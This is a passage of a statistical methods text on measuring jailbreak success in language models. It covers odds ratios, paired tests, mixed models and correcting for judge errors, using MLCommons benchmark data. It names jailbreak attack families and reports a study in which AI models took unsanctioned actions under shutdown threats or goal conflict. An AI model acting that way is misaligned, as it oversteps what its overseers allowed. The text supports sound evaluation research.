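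An exact 95% interval avoids the large-sample approximation behind the standard error. After zero successes in n responses, its upper limit is the value of p at which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.025, which is 7.1% for 50 responses and 0.7% for 500. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) recommends reporting such uncertainty and describes jailbreak evaluations that used as few as 40 requests. Even with 75 successes in 150 trials, the exact interval runs from 41.7% to 58.3%.

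For an odds ratio, the exact method holds the total number of successes fixed and calculates the probability of each possible split between attack and control. If all 30 successes occur in the attack condition, the interval has no upper limit, but its lower limit is 16 because a smaller odds ratio would make that split improbable. Exact intervals tend to be wider than necessary. The mid-P variant counts only half the probability of the observed result, which raises the lower limit from 16 to 21.

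The odds ratio estimate reported with Fisher's exact test is infinite when the control has no successes, and it is biased upwards in other small samples. In *Bias of Odds Ratio Estimate in Fisher's Exact Test*, Liu (2026) repeatedly drew samples of 100 from a population with a true odds ratio of 9.33, and the estimates averaged 11.15. Liu corrects the bias by resampling the data, but discards every sample with a zero count.

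**Firth's penalised likelihood.** The statistician David Firth proposed adding a penalty to the log-likelihood, the function that a logistic regression maximises. The penalty is half the logarithm of the information the data carry about the coefficients. For one condition with s successes and f failures, that information is proportional to p(1 − p), so the function becomes

s ln p + f ln(1 − p) + ½ ln[p(1 − p)] = (s + ½) ln p + (f + ½) ln(1 − p)

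For a single comparison of attack and control, Firth's method is therefore the same as adding 0.5 to each count, and it gives the same 150 and 1,500. Its advantage is that it also works for regressions with several variables and always returns finite estimates. In *Bias in Odds Ratios From Logistic Regression Methods With Sparse Data Sets*, Gosho, Ohigashi and colleagues (2023) simulated data with 5 to 20 expected events and found considerable bias in the odds ratios from ordinary regression, Firth's method and the exact method.

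A Bayesian prior specifies which values are plausible before the researcher sees the data. Greenland and colleagues favour one that puts the odds ratio between 1/39 and 39 with 95% probability, which is equivalent to adding one success and one failure as a separate record. In the leukaemia study, this prior reduces the odds ratio from 57 to 11.6, while adding 0.5 reduces it to 30.3. A weaker prior, with a 95% range of 1/648 to 648, gives 22.2, and a stronger one, with a range of 1/4 to 4, gives 2.4.

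Gosho and colleagues found that priors of this kind reduced bias when a real effect existed, while a different family of priors worked better when there was no effect. A range of 1/39 to 39 may be too narrow for jailbreaks, since the poetry attack reached an odds ratio of 41 on one model. The estimated odds ratio also still depends on sample size. In the imaginary studies, the prior roughly halves both odds ratios, but one is still more than ten times the other.

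A prior on the baseline is more useful here, if comparable data exist. Suppose earlier tests of very similar models found 2 successes in 500 plain requests. Adding the new controls, 0 in 50 and 0 in 500, gives baselines of 2 in 550 and 2 in 1,000, and odds ratios of about 410 and 750. The odds ratios still differ because the larger control sample has 450 more responses, none of them successes. Readers can also check whether the earlier models were similar enough.

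**Reporting a bound.** If no such data exist, the most informative result is a bound. The smaller study could report 0 of 50 successes in the control and 30 of 50 under attack, a baseline of at most 7.1%, and an odds ratio of at least 16. The larger study could report an odds ratio of at least 199. A true odds ratio of 500 would satisfy both bounds, so the higher bound is not evidence of a stronger attack.

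The percentage-point difference is 60 points in both studies and can be calculated without a correction. Its confidence interval needs a method that accounts for uncertainty in the observed rate of zero. Newcombe's method, which combines separate intervals for the two rates, gives 44 to 72 points for the smaller study.

If neither condition has any successes, the data contain no information about the ratio. Deeks and colleagues note that medical reviewers normally exclude such studies when pooling odds ratios. A researcher testing a jailbreak can still report an upper limit on each success rate.

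### The MLCommons hazard table

The MLCommons benchmark shows how small control samples can affect a whole pattern of results. Maple and colleagues gave eight open-weight systems 24 plain requests, called seeds, for each hazard, which makes 192 control responses per hazard. They also put the seeds through twelve attacks, but excluded one attack because the judge could not score it reliably. If every seed went through each of the other eleven, each hazard has 2,112 attacked responses. The published baselines all match whole counts out of 192, and the published attack rates match or come very close to whole counts out of 2,112.

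| Hazard | Unsafe controls, of 192 | Baseline | Attack | Gap in points | Odds ratio (naive 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 3 | 1.56% | 16.67% | +15.11 | 12.6 (4.0 to 40) |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 7 | 3.65% | 17.85% | +14.20 | 5.7 (2.7 to 12.3) |
| Child sexual exploitation | 10 | 5.21% | 14.78% | +9.57 | 3.2 (1.7 to 6.0) |
| Sex-related crimes | 14 | 7.29% | 16.87% | +9.58 | 2.6 (1.5 to 4.5) |
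| Non-violent crimes | 17 | 8.85% | 20.45% | +11.59 | 2.6 (1.6 to 4.4) |
| Defamation | 22 | 11.46% | 19.74% | +8.29 | 1.9 (1.2 to 3.0) |
| Intellectual property | 27 | 14.06% | 22.66% | +8.60 | 1.8 (1.2 to 2.7) |
| Suicide and self-harm | 27 | 14.06% | 16.05% | +1.99 | 1.2 (0.8 to 1.8) |
| Hate | 34 | 17.71% | 21.79% | +4.08 | 1.3 (0.9 to 1.9) |
| Privacy | 34 | 17.71% | 20.60% | +2.89 | 1.2 (0.8 to 1.8) |
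| Sexual content | 39 | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 | 0.8 (0.6 to 1.2) |

The gap shrinks as the baseline rises, with a correlation of −0.91 across the eleven hazards. This correlation alone is not enough to conclude that attacks do the most damage where models are normally safest.

### Why the correlation proves little

The gap is the attack rate minus the baseline, so the baseline appears on both sides of the correlation, once with a minus sign. Statisticians call this mathematical coupling. If the attack rates had nothing to do with the baselines, the expected correlation between baseline and gap would be

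−SD(baseline) / √[SD(baseline)² + SD(attack)²]

where SD is the standard deviation across hazards. Here the baselines have a standard deviation of 6.2 points and the attack rates one of 2.5, which gives −0.93. Shuffling the attack rates at random among the hazards would typically produce a correlation about as strong as the one in the table. The only information in the −0.91 is that baselines vary more between hazards than attack rates do.

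Part of that extra variation is sampling error, which causes regression to the mean. A hazard with an unusually low measured baseline probably has a low true rate, but its sample was probably also somewhat lucky. If that luck does not recur under attack, the measured gap is too wide. For hazards with unusually high baselines, the gap tends to be too narrow. Maple and colleagues used the same seeds in both conditions, so luck from seeds that are easy to refuse both plain and disguised does recur and partly cancels, but random variation between responses does not.

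The seed selection may show regression to the mean. Maple and colleagues first ran about 12,000 candidate requests on 12 systems and kept only those that drew at least two unsafe responses, a rate of 16.7% or more. From these they took the requests with the most safe responses, and two reviewers chose the final 24 per hazard. When they sent the chosen seeds to the eight benchmark systems, only 11.1% of responses were unsafe. Requests that barely pass such a filter often pass by luck, so a lower rate on retesting is expected, though differences between the two groups of systems could also explain the fall. Maple and colleagues were right to measure the baseline again, because reusing the screening results would have made the attacks look weaker.

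### Room to move and refusals to bypass

Maple and colleagues suggest that unsafe-response rates have less room to rise at high baselines and that attacks have more refusals to bypass at low ones. Both explanations depend on the share of requests that do not already draw an unsafe response, which is 98% for violent crimes and 80% for sexual content. If the attacks converted the same proportion of these requests in both categories, a gap of 15.1 points on violent crimes would correspond to 12.2 on sexual content. The actual gap on sexual content is −2.6, so limited room accounts for about 3 of the nearly 18 points between the two categories.

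A constant odds ratio would produce the opposite of the observed pattern, because baselines of 20% or less are far below the 100% ceiling. The overall rates, 11.08% and 18.65%, give an odds ratio of 1.84. If that ratio held for every hazard, the gap would be 1.3 percentage points on violent crimes and 11.6 on sexual content.

The explanation about refusals works only if attacks overturn a larger share of refusals where models refuse most reliably. To explain why this would happen, Maple and colleagues propose that systems refuse violent requests because they recognise them, and that the attacks disguise the requests so that the systems no longer recognise them. If so, disguised requests would draw unsafe answers about equally often whatever their subject, which fits the narrow range of attack rates. But each rate averages eleven attacks, which would narrow the range anyway.

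Some attacks may also suppress unsafe answers. Role-play and template attacks produced unsafe responses 35.7% of the time, while encoding tricks, direct overrides and two kinds of text perturbation produced them only 12.0% to 14.9% of the time. A system that cannot read an encoded request gives a harmless answer even if it would have answered the plain version unsafely, which lowers the rate of unsafe responses most where the baseline is high.

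A straight line through the eleven pairs of rates fits a simple version of this idea, in which attacks turn 16% of safe responses into unsafe ones and 63% of unsafe responses into safe ones. Errors in the baselines make the line flatter, so the 63% estimate is probably too high.

### How much of the baseline variation is noise

How much of the difference between baselines is real depends on whether the eight systems respond similarly to each seed. If they respond independently, each hazard has 192 separate observations. The sampling variance then averages about 5 squared percentage points, or 13% of the observed variance of 39, so most of the differences between baselines would be real.

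If instead all eight systems always produced the same result on a seed, each hazard would effectively have only 24 observations. The sampling variance would then be about 40, enough to account for all the variation in the table. The systems can't have agreed completely, because some counts are not multiples of eight. With a moderate correlation of 0.3 between systems' responses to the same seed, noise would account for about 39% of the variance. The published totals are not enough to determine the actual share, but a mixed model fitted to the responses to individual seeds could estimate it by separating variation between requests from variation between responses.

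The attacks almost certainly raise the unsafe rate for violent crimes. Even if the control counted as only 24 independent responses, all 24 would be safe only about 1% of the time if the true unsafe rate were 16.7%. The order of the hazards is much less certain, and the judge's frequent errors add to the doubt. Maple and colleagues identify the 24-seed baseline as the smallest sample in their procedure and the easiest to enlarge. They also withheld hazard-level results for individual systems, partly because they could not give adequate margins of error.

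### Tuning a test before measuring its control

Regression to the mean is more dangerous when researchers adjust a test until it produces an effect, a problem Järviniemi and colleagues call circular analysis. In their example, a model facing shutdown does nothing wrong at first. The researchers change the scenario repeatedly until the model misbehaves, then remove the threat of shutdown as a control. Misbehaviour would probably fall even if the threat had no influence, because they chose the version with the threat for its high rate of misbehaviour and did not select the control that way.

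The same can happen with a jailbreak. Suppose a researcher tries 20 wordings on 50 requests each, and all of them have a true success rate of 10%. The best wording will score about 18.5% on average. Compared with a fresh control that also succeeds 10% of the time, it will appear to add 8.5 points, although its true effect is zero. Retesting the winning wording on new requests would remove this bias.

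Järviniemi and colleagues reduced the risk by testing each change on randomly chosen scenario versions and models. Maple and colleagues selected the settings that worked best for each attack on about 15 development requests, then kept those requests out of the benchmark. However, they chose the settings using Qwen 2.5 7B, one of the eight systems in the final test, and acknowledge that this may have inflated that model's gap.

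### Dividing responses between control and attack

The best division of a fixed number of responses depends on the measure. The standard error of the percentage-point difference is smallest when

n₁/n₀ = √[p₁(1 − p₁)] / √[p₀(1 − p₀)]

For the log-odds shift, the best ratio is exactly the reciprocal. With the violent crimes rates, the attack condition should have three times as many responses as the control for the point difference, and the control should have three times as many as the attack for the odds ratio. The following divisions all use the benchmark's 2,304 responses per hazard and treat them as independent:

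| Control | Attack | Standard error of the difference | 95% interval for the odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 192 | 2,112 | 1.21 points | 4.0 to 40 |
| 576 | 1,728 | 1.03 points | 6.4 to 25 |
| 1,152 | 1,152 | 1.16 points | 7.7 to 21 |
| 1,728 | 576 | 1.58 points | 8.1 to 20 |

An even split is a good default because its standard error is only 12% above the minimum on both measures. The benchmark's actual split has a larger standard error on both.

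When a study compares each of several attacks with one shared control, the ideal control size depends on the number of attacks. With k attacks, the ratio of the control's size to each attack's sample size should be √k times what it would be for one attack. For eleven attacks at these rates, the control should be about 1.1 times the size of each attack's sample for the percentage-point difference, and about ten times the size for the odds ratio. The benchmark uses samples of 192 for the control and for each attack. That is close to ideal for the percentage-point gaps it reports, but the control is far too small for odds ratios.

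Extra control responses should come from new requests where possible, because repeating the same 24 cannot show how systems would respond to other requests. The same 2,304 responses could cover 144 requests per hazard instead of 24 if each system received every request once plain and once under a randomly assigned attack. This design keeps the pairing and gives the even split in the table, but it does not allow all eleven attacks to be compared on the same request.

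A researcher who needs an odds ratio can also choose the control sample size based on the expected number of control successes. About 8 successes are needed to keep the control's contribution to the 95% interval within a factor of 2 in either direction, and about 23 to keep it within a factor of 1.5. At a baseline success rate of 1%, that means roughly 800 and 2,300 independent control responses, respectively.

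## Combining requests and models with different baselines

A benchmark's success rate is an average over requests, and models refuse some requests far more reliably than others. Even when the odds ratio is the same for every request, the odds ratio calculated from these averages can be different. This property, called non-collapsibility, can make two equally susceptible models look different.

Suppose an attack multiplies the odds of success by 9 on every request in a 200-request benchmark. Without the attack, model A complies with each of 100 hard requests 10% of the time and each of 100 easy ones 50% of the time. Model B complies with every request 30% of the time.

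| Requests | Baseline | Attack | Points | Relative risk | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, hard | 10% | 50% | +40 | 5.0 | 9 |
| Model A, easy | 50% | 90% | +40 | 1.8 | 9 |
| Model A, all | 30% | 70% | +40 | 2.3 | 5.4 |
| Model B, all | 30% | 79.4% | +49.4 | 2.6 | 9 |

Model A's pooled odds rise from 30/70 to 70/30, an odds ratio of 5.4, although the ratio is 9 on each half of the benchmark. A reader who saw only the two "all" rows would conclude that the attack works better on model B.

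Colnet, Josse and colleagues (2023), in *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference*, call a measure collapsible if its pooled value is always a weighted average of the subgroup values. The percentage-point difference is collapsible, with each group weighted by its size. The relative risk is also collapsible, with each group weighted by its share of the control successes, which gives (10 × 5.0 + 50 × 1.8)/60 = 2.3 here. The odds ratio is not collapsible, because it is 9 in both groups but not 9 when they are pooled. In one of the paper's examples, a drug has an odds ratio of about 0.17 in women and in men, but 0.26 when the two groups are combined.

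The percentage-point difference is collapsible, but it doesn't measure susceptibility. Models A and B still differ by 9.4 points on this measure, even though the attack shifts the log-odds of every request by the same amount on both.

Applying an odds ratio of 9 to the average baseline gives a higher success rate (79.4%) than applying it to each baseline and then averaging (70%). *Making apples from oranges* (Daniel, Zhang and Farewell, 2020) explains that this happens because of the shape of the curve that links a request's baseline to its success rate under attack. An odds ratio of 9 turns a baseline of p into 9p/(1 + 8p), a curve that flattens as it approaches 100%. With a constant point difference or relative risk, the line is straight, so the order makes no difference.

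The flattening matters more when the baselines are further apart. In each row below, the average baseline is 30% and the odds ratio is 9 in both halves of the benchmark:

| Baselines of the two halves | Pooled rate under attack | Gain in points | Pooled odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% and 30% | 79.4% | 49.4 | 9.0 |
| 20% and 40% | 77.5% | 47.5 | 8.0 |
| 10% and 50% | 70.0% | 40.0 | 5.4 |
| 5% and 55% | 61.9% | 31.9 | 3.8 |
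| 1% and 59% | 50.6% | 20.6 | 2.4 |

Daniel and colleagues give a more extreme case, in which an odds ratio of 10 for every individual becomes about 1.6 after pooling. Collecting more responses doesn't close this gap, because sampling error doesn't cause it.

### Confounding and Simpson's paradox

Confounding means that the two conditions differ in something relevant besides the attack, such as the mix of requests. Model A's results have no confounding because both conditions use the same 200 requests.

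In *Confounding and Collapsibility in Causal Inference* (1999), Greenland, Robins and Pearl show that a pooled odds ratio can differ from the odds ratio within each group without confounding, and can match it despite confounding. In their example, a treatment raises an outcome from 60% to 80% in one group and from 20% to 40% in another group of the same size. The odds ratio is 2.67 in each group and 2.25 overall, but there is no bias because 2.25 is correct for the whole population. They then change the untreated comparison group so that only 40% of it comes from the high-rate group, which lowers its rate from 40% to 36%. The pooled odds ratio becomes 2.67, matching both groups, but the comparison is now confounded and the difference in rates rises from 20 to 24 percentage points.

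The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* describes the paradox as an association that appears, disappears or reverses when a population is divided into subgroups. For example, an attack might raise the success rate from 10% to 20% on hard requests and from 50% to 60% on easy ones. If hard requests make up 10% of the control condition and 90% of the attack condition, this unequal mix makes the pooled rate fall from 46% to 24%, and the attack appears to make the model safer. When both conditions contain the same requests, an attack that raises every request's success rate must also raise the average, so non-collapsibility alone cannot reverse the direction of the effect. Greenland, Robins and Pearl note that some statisticians nevertheless use "Simpson's paradox" for any case of non-collapsibility.

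Sending the same requests in both conditions therefore removes confounding by request but does not remove non-collapsibility, which requires analyzing individual requests.

### Keeping the pairs

The first step is to keep one row of data per response, with the request, model, condition, repeat number and judge's label. Totals are not enough because they don't show whether requests had different baselines. Model A's pooled rates of 30% and 70% would be the same if every request had started at 30% and the odds ratio had been 5.4.

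If a model receives each request once plain and once under attack, the results fit in a table named after the psychologist Quinn McNemar. These are the expected counts for model A, assuming that the two responses to a request are independent given its success rates:

| | Attack succeeds | Attack fails |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request succeeds | 50 | 10 |
| Plain request fails | 90 | 50 |

The conditional odds ratio is the number of requests that succeeded only with the attack divided by the number that succeeded only without it. Here it is 90/10 = 9. For model B, the expected counts are about 111 and 12, which also give 9, so the paired analysis correctly shows that the two models are equally susceptible. It works because each request's baseline cancels out, as in the Rasch model.

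The same table gives the percentage-point difference, (90 − 10)/200 = 40 points. With f requests that succeeded only under attack and g that succeeded only when plain, out of n, its standard error is

√[f + g − (f − g)²/n] / n

This is 4.1 points for model A, compared with 4.6 from the formula for unpaired data. The log of the conditional odds ratio has a standard error of √(1/f + 1/g) = 0.33, so the 95% interval for the ratio runs from 4.7 to 17.3. Most of that width comes from the small number of requests, ten, that succeeded only in plain form.

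McNemar's test checks whether an attack has any effect. If it has none, a request whose result changed is equally likely to have changed in either direction, so the 90-to-10 split should look like the result of 100 fair coin tosses. *The aggregation paradox for statistical rankings and nonparametric tests* gives this binomial form. In *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) favour the mid-P version when few requests changed, because the exact test is too cautious. *TRIAGE*, a review of methods for evaluating medical AI, notes that McNemar's test also suits comparisons of two classifiers on the same data. Jailbreak researchers can likewise use it to compare two attacks or two models that received the same requests.

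If the odds ratio varies between requests, f/g estimates a weighted average of those odds ratios. A request with a baseline success rate of p₀ and a success rate of p₁ under attack has a weight of p₀(1 − p₁), so requests that almost never succeed without the attack get very little weight.

### Requests that always fail or always succeed

The 100 requests on which model A gave the same result both times have no influence on the conditional odds ratio. Adding more of them changes the percentage-point difference and the pooled odds ratio:

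| Request set | Baseline | Attack | Points | Pooled odds ratio | Conditional odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 200 | 30% | 70% | +40 | 5.4 | 9 |
| With 1,000 that always fail | 5% | 11.7% | +6.7 | 2.5 | 9 |
| With 1,000 that always succeed | 88.3% | 95% | +6.7 | 2.5 | 9 |

A request that fails both times is compatible with almost any odds ratio. If its true baseline success rate is one in a billion, it will almost certainly keep failing even when an attack multiplies the odds by a thousand. The conditional odds ratio of 9 in the second row is therefore estimated from only 100 of the 1,200 requests, and a paper that reports it should give both counts.

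Sampling each request repeatedly makes more requests informative about the odds ratio. With ten plain and ten attacked responses, a request is informative unless all twenty have the same result. A request that fails all ten times when plain and succeeds all ten times under attack is strong evidence of a large effect, even though its success rates are 0% and 100%.

Conditional logistic regression extends the paired calculation to several variables. It gives each matched set its own intercept (its baseline log-odds), then removes these intercepts by holding the number of successes in each set fixed. *Sparse conditional logistic regression for analyzing large-scale matched data from epidemiological studies* describes the method for patients matched with healthy controls. For jailbreaks, each request is a matched set.

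An ordinary logistic regression with a separate intercept for every request exaggerates the odds ratio when each request has only one response per condition. On model A it would estimate an odds ratio of 81, the square of the correct value of 9, because it must estimate 200 intercepts from only 400 responses.

### A mixed model for several models and requests

Because the conditional analysis removes the baselines, it cannot predict success rates. A mixed logistic model keeps them and can handle many models and requests at once. For model m and request i, it can take the form

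log-odds of success = α + u_m + v_i + w_mi + (β + b_m + c_i) × attack

where "attack" is 1 under attack and 0 in the control condition. The first four terms describe the baseline:

- α is the overall level
- u_m is the model's general readiness to comply
- v_i is how easily the request succeeds across models
- w_mi allows a model to treat one request unusually strictly or leniently

The attack's average log-odds shift is β, and b_m and c_i are how far the shift for model m and request i differs from that average. Researchers can compare models' susceptibility to the attack using b_m.

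The mixed model treats each set of varying terms as draws from a normal distribution and estimates their spread. This pulls the estimates for poorly measured requests towards the average, much as penalised estimation does with zero counts. The model also accounts for the similarity between repeated responses to the same request, which textbook intervals ignore, making them too narrow.

Estimating all these terms requires enough data. Three or four models are too few to estimate how widely models vary, so it is safer to give each model its own ordinary coefficient. Either repeated runs or many models are needed to tell whether an attack's effect really differs between requests or only appears to by chance.

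Unlike the conditional analysis, a mixed model uses requests that never succeed. They lower the estimated average and widen the estimated spread of baselines. But the model also assumes that the baselines of these requests are in the lower tail of a normal distribution, and that the attack shifts them about as much as any others. If a filter blocks some requests completely, this is false, and a model with a separate class of requests that can never succeed would be more accurate.

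### Converting the results back to rates

Standardisation converts the fitted model's log-odds back into success rates. Daniel and colleagues describe the steps:

1. Predict every request's success rate without the attack.
2. Predict every request's success rate with the attack.
3. Average each set of predictions.
4. Compare the two averages.

For model A, the two averages are 30% and 70%, a gain of 40 points. We can also use them to calculate a relative risk or a pooled odds ratio. Huitfeldt, Stensrud and Suzuki (2016) point out in *On the collapsibility of measures of effect in the counterfactual causal framework* that standardising the two rates separately is valid for any measure, so collapsibility no longer matters at this stage.

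A common shortcut is to make one prediction for an "average" request, with all the varying terms set to zero. On the log-odds scale, the midpoint between model A's baselines of 10% and 50% is 25%. An odds ratio of 9 raises this to 75%, a gain of 50 points, but the actual gain is 40 points on every request. Phillippo, Remiro-Azócar and colleagues (2025) reject the equivalent shortcut in medicine in *Effect modification and non-collapsibility together may lead to conflicting treatment decisions*, because often no patient could have the average value of every characteristic.

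When comparing two models, researchers should make the predictions for the same list of requests. They can weight the list to match the requests they expect in real use. To get a confidence interval, they can repeat the whole procedure on many resampled sets of requests.

If attack effects vary between requests, averaging the log-odds shifts and averaging the rates can rank two attacks in opposite orders. Consider a benchmark split equally between requests with baselines of 1% and 50%:

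| Attack | From 1% | From 50% | Average gain in points | Odds ratio from the average log-odds shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 20% | 55% | +12 | 5.5 |
| Y | 2% | 85% | +18 | 3.4 |

Phillippo and colleagues explain that one average shows which treatment has the greater effect on individuals on average, while the other shows which treatment changes the number of events more. A defender counting harmful answers should worry more about Y. Someone studying what weakens refusals could reasonably be more interested in X.

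Neither ranking applies to an attacker who can choose a method for each request. In one of Phillippo and colleagues' examples, the treatment with the fewest harmful events overall is not the best for any patient, because each subgroup does better on a different treatment. Similarly, an attacker who used X on the first half of this benchmark and Y on the second would succeed 52.5% of the time, compared with 43.5% using Y alone.

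### Why coefficients from different regressions are hard to compare

The size of a logistic coefficient depends on what else is in the regression. For model A, a regression with the attack as its only variable gives a log-odds shift of ln 5.4, or 1.69. Adding a variable for hard and easy requests raises the shift to ln 9, or 2.20, even though the data are the same and there is no confounding to correct. A linear regression would give 40 percentage points with or without that variable.

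Carina Mood warned in 2010 that researchers therefore cannot compare logistic coefficients across regression models or samples as they would linear ones. In the threshold picture, where an AI model complies if its hidden resistance falls low enough, a logistic regression measures effects in units set by the variation in resistance it leaves unexplained. Explaining more of that variation shrinks the unit, so the same effect gets a larger coefficient. Daniel and colleagues note that adding ever more variables can make a coefficient arbitrarily large. Each set of variables defines a different quantity, so coefficients from regressions with different sets are not directly comparable.

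Different datasets cause the same problem even when the regressions use the same variables. *Evaluation of randomized controlled trials*, a tutorial for mental health researchers, warns that an adjusted odds ratio depends on how the adjustment variables are distributed in the trial. For jailbreaks, the pooled odds ratio depends on how much the requests' baselines vary. If the baseline log-odds follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the pooled log-odds shift is roughly the shift on each request divided by √(1 + 0.35σ²). An odds ratio of 9 on every request would give a pooled odds ratio of about 6.6 on a benchmark where σ is 1, and about 3 where σ is 3.

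This is also a reason to be cautious about Pal's comparison of twelve models, where the pooled odds ratio was 18 on the smallest model and 6 on Gemini-2.5-Pro. Every model received the same requests, but the baselines may have varied more across requests on some models than on others. If the smallest model's refusals depended less on the request, its pooled odds ratio would be higher even if the attack shifted each request by the same amount on both models.

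Researchers can avoid the problem by fitting one mixed model to all the datasets, with a separate spread of baselines for each AI model, or by comparing standardised rates.

### Two meanings of interaction

To test whether an attack affects one model more than another, researchers often add an interaction term, attack × model, to a logistic regression. Its coefficient is the difference between the two log-odds shifts. It is not the difference between the two gains in percentage points, and the two can even have opposite signs:

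| Model | Baseline | Attack | Gain in points | Odds ratio | Log-odds shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 2% | 20% | +18 | 12.3 | 2.51 |
| D | 40% | 70% | +30 | 3.5 | 1.25 |

The interaction coefficient for model D is −1.25, which suggests that the attack affects it less than model C, but model D's success rate rises by 12 points more. The coefficient and its p-value apply only to the difference in log-odds, not the difference in points. The economists Chunrong Ai and Edward Norton drew attention to this distinction in 2003. To test the difference in points, a researcher can standardise the rates for each model, subtract one model's gain from the other's and calculate an interval by resampling requests.

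Colnet and colleagues argue that any claim that an effect varies should name the measure. They cite a blood-pressure treatment that multiplies the risk of stroke by 0.6 in both higher-risk and lower-risk patients. Its effect is the same in both groups when measured by relative risk, but preventing one stroke requires treating 13 higher-risk patients or 167 lower-risk ones.

### Separate baselines with shared effects

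The AI Security Institute's study of unsanctioned behaviour, which also argued for odds ratios, had to combine 23 models and 11 test environments with very different baselines. When Järviniemi and colleagues pool them, the regression has the form

log-odds = b_ME + c₁(F₁) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂)

The pooled analysis gives each combination of a model M and an environment E its own intercept b_ME, 253 in all, but assumes that the effects c₁ to c₁₂ of the 12 features are the same for every combination. The analysis is Bayesian. The prior for each intercept is centred on −3, which corresponds to a rate of about 5%, and the prior for each effect is centred on zero. This is simpler than a mixed model because it doesn't estimate how widely the intercepts spread or let the effects vary between combinations.

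The separate intercepts stop differences between models and environments from shrinking the odds ratios. Some shrinkage may remain because the regression leaves out secondary details that varied within each environment.

In 74 of the 253 combinations, no sample showed unsanctioned behaviour. The prior keeps those intercepts finite, but these combinations provide almost no information about the features' effects. GPT-5 showed no unsanctioned behaviour in ten of its 11 environments, so nearly all the evidence about it comes from the remaining one, where 678 of 2,248 samples showed the behaviour.

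The assumption of equal effects is clearly wrong for one feature, the amount of irrelevant material in the environment. More irrelevant material increased unsanctioned behaviour in Anthropic's models, reduced it in Meta's and made almost no difference in Google's. A shared coefficient could average these effects to about zero, making it look as if the feature doesn't matter.

The assumption holds better for a conflict between the model's goals and the humans' goals. Järviniemi and colleagues also fitted a separate regression to each of the 253 combinations, and where goal instructions or goal conflict had a clear effect, the effect was in the expected direction 92% of the time. This supports assuming that the effects have the same direction across combinations, but not that they have the same size. Goal conflict had an especially large effect on the newest Claude models, most of all in an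 environment about buying computer chips, where those models almost never took the unsanctioned action without the conflict.

Shared effects can also make intervals too narrow, because thousands of samples from one environment count as evidence about environments in general. The researchers reduce this problem by giving equal weight to each model and less weight to related environments, which they call "somewhat unprincipled". They describe a better alternative, in which each model has a typical sensitivity to each feature and its sensitivity in any one environment varies around that value. A very large sample from one environment would then count as a single observation of the model's typical sensitivity. They did not fit this version, because precise estimates would have required many more than 11 environments.

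## Correcting for judge errors at very low and very high rates

The calculations so far assume that the judge's labels are correct. But judges miss some successes and count some failures as successes. These errors distort ratios and odds most when rates are near 0% or 100%, so they can hide a difference between two models or create a false one.

### How errors move the observed rate

A judge's sensitivity, se, is the share of real successes that it labels as successes. Its false-positive rate, fp, is the share of real failures that it labels as successes. Researchers estimate both by comparing the judge's labels with human ones, so both depend on what the human checkers count as a success. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026), for example, counts partial successes as successes.

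If the true success rate is p, the judge correctly flags a share se of the successes and wrongly flags a share fp of the failures. The observed rate is therefore

q = se × p + fp × (1 − p)

and solving for p gives

p = (q − fp)/(se − fp)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen proposed in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) apply it to language-model judges.

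Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. A model that never complies then has an observed rate of 1%, and a model that always complies has one of 90%. The false-positive rate acts as an artificial floor and the sensitivity as an artificial ceiling. The formula for the true odds shows this directly:

p/(1 − p) = (q − fp)/(se − q)

The true odds are the distance above the floor divided by the distance below the ceiling. The uncorrected odds, q/(1 − q), measure those distances from 0% and 100% instead. This is what the same judge does to three real effects:

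| True change | Observed change | Points, true and observed | Relative risk, true and observed | Odds ratio, true and observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 10% | 1.9% to 9.9% | 9.0, 8.0 | 10.0, 5.2 | 11.0, 5.7 |
| 30% to 60% | 27.7% to 54.4% | 30.0, 26.7 | 2.00, 1.96 | 3.5, 3.1 |
| 90% to 99% | 81.1% to 89.1% | 9.0, 8.0 | 1.10, 1.10 | 11.0, 1.9 |

The percentage-point difference shrinks by the same factor, se − fp = 0.89, at every baseline. Only false positives distort the relative risk, because they inflate a low baseline proportionally more than a high attack rate. Without them, the sensitivity would cancel and the relative risk would be exactly right. The relative risk of refusal is instead distorted only by missed successes, which the judge counts as refusals. In the last row, refusals fall to a tenth of their former level but appear to fall only to 58% of it. Both kinds of error distort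 the odds ratio.

On any of these measures, if a judge makes errors at the same rates in both conditions and flags real successes more often than failures, the errors can only make an attack's effect look smaller. Comparisons between models are less reliable, because how much the effect shrinks depends on each model's baseline.

### Small and large models under an imperfect judge

In Pal's study of twelve models, the average log-odds shift was 0.33 higher for the six small models than for the six large ones. Pal recalculated the shifts assuming the judge had a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. On Qwen2.5-72B, the baseline falls from 1.8% to 0.9% and the attack rate rises from 12.6% to 13.0%, so the shift rises from 2.06 to 2.80. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, the shift rises less, from 2.90 to 3.27. The average shift becomes 2.59 for small models and 2.56 for large ones, so the difference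 shrinks from 0.33 to 0.03.

The result is very sensitive to the assumptions. Applying the same correction to Pal's published rates with other error rates gives these differences between the two averages:

| Assumed false-positive rate | Sensitivity 100% | Sensitivity 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| 0.5% | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| 1% | −0.11 | 0.03 |
| 1.5% | −0.68 | −0.54 |

The two kinds of error bias the comparison between small and large models in opposite directions. Missed successes mainly affect the small models, whose attack rates reach 71%, close to the ceiling, while false positives mainly affect the large models, most of which have baselines near 2%. If the judge wrongly flags 1.5% of failures as successes, the large models are the more susceptible group on this scale.

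If the judge's false-positive rate is above about 1.8%, the lowest baselines could consist entirely of errors, and their corrected log-odds are undefined. Judges of the kind Pal used have a published false-positive rate of about 12% on another dataset, which is higher than ten of the twelve baselines. Pal argues that judges are much less likely to misclassify an easy refusal than a borderline reply, and the low baselines support this.

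The gains in percentage points are much more stable. The correction multiplies all of them by 1.12, so their nearly eightfold spread stays the same.

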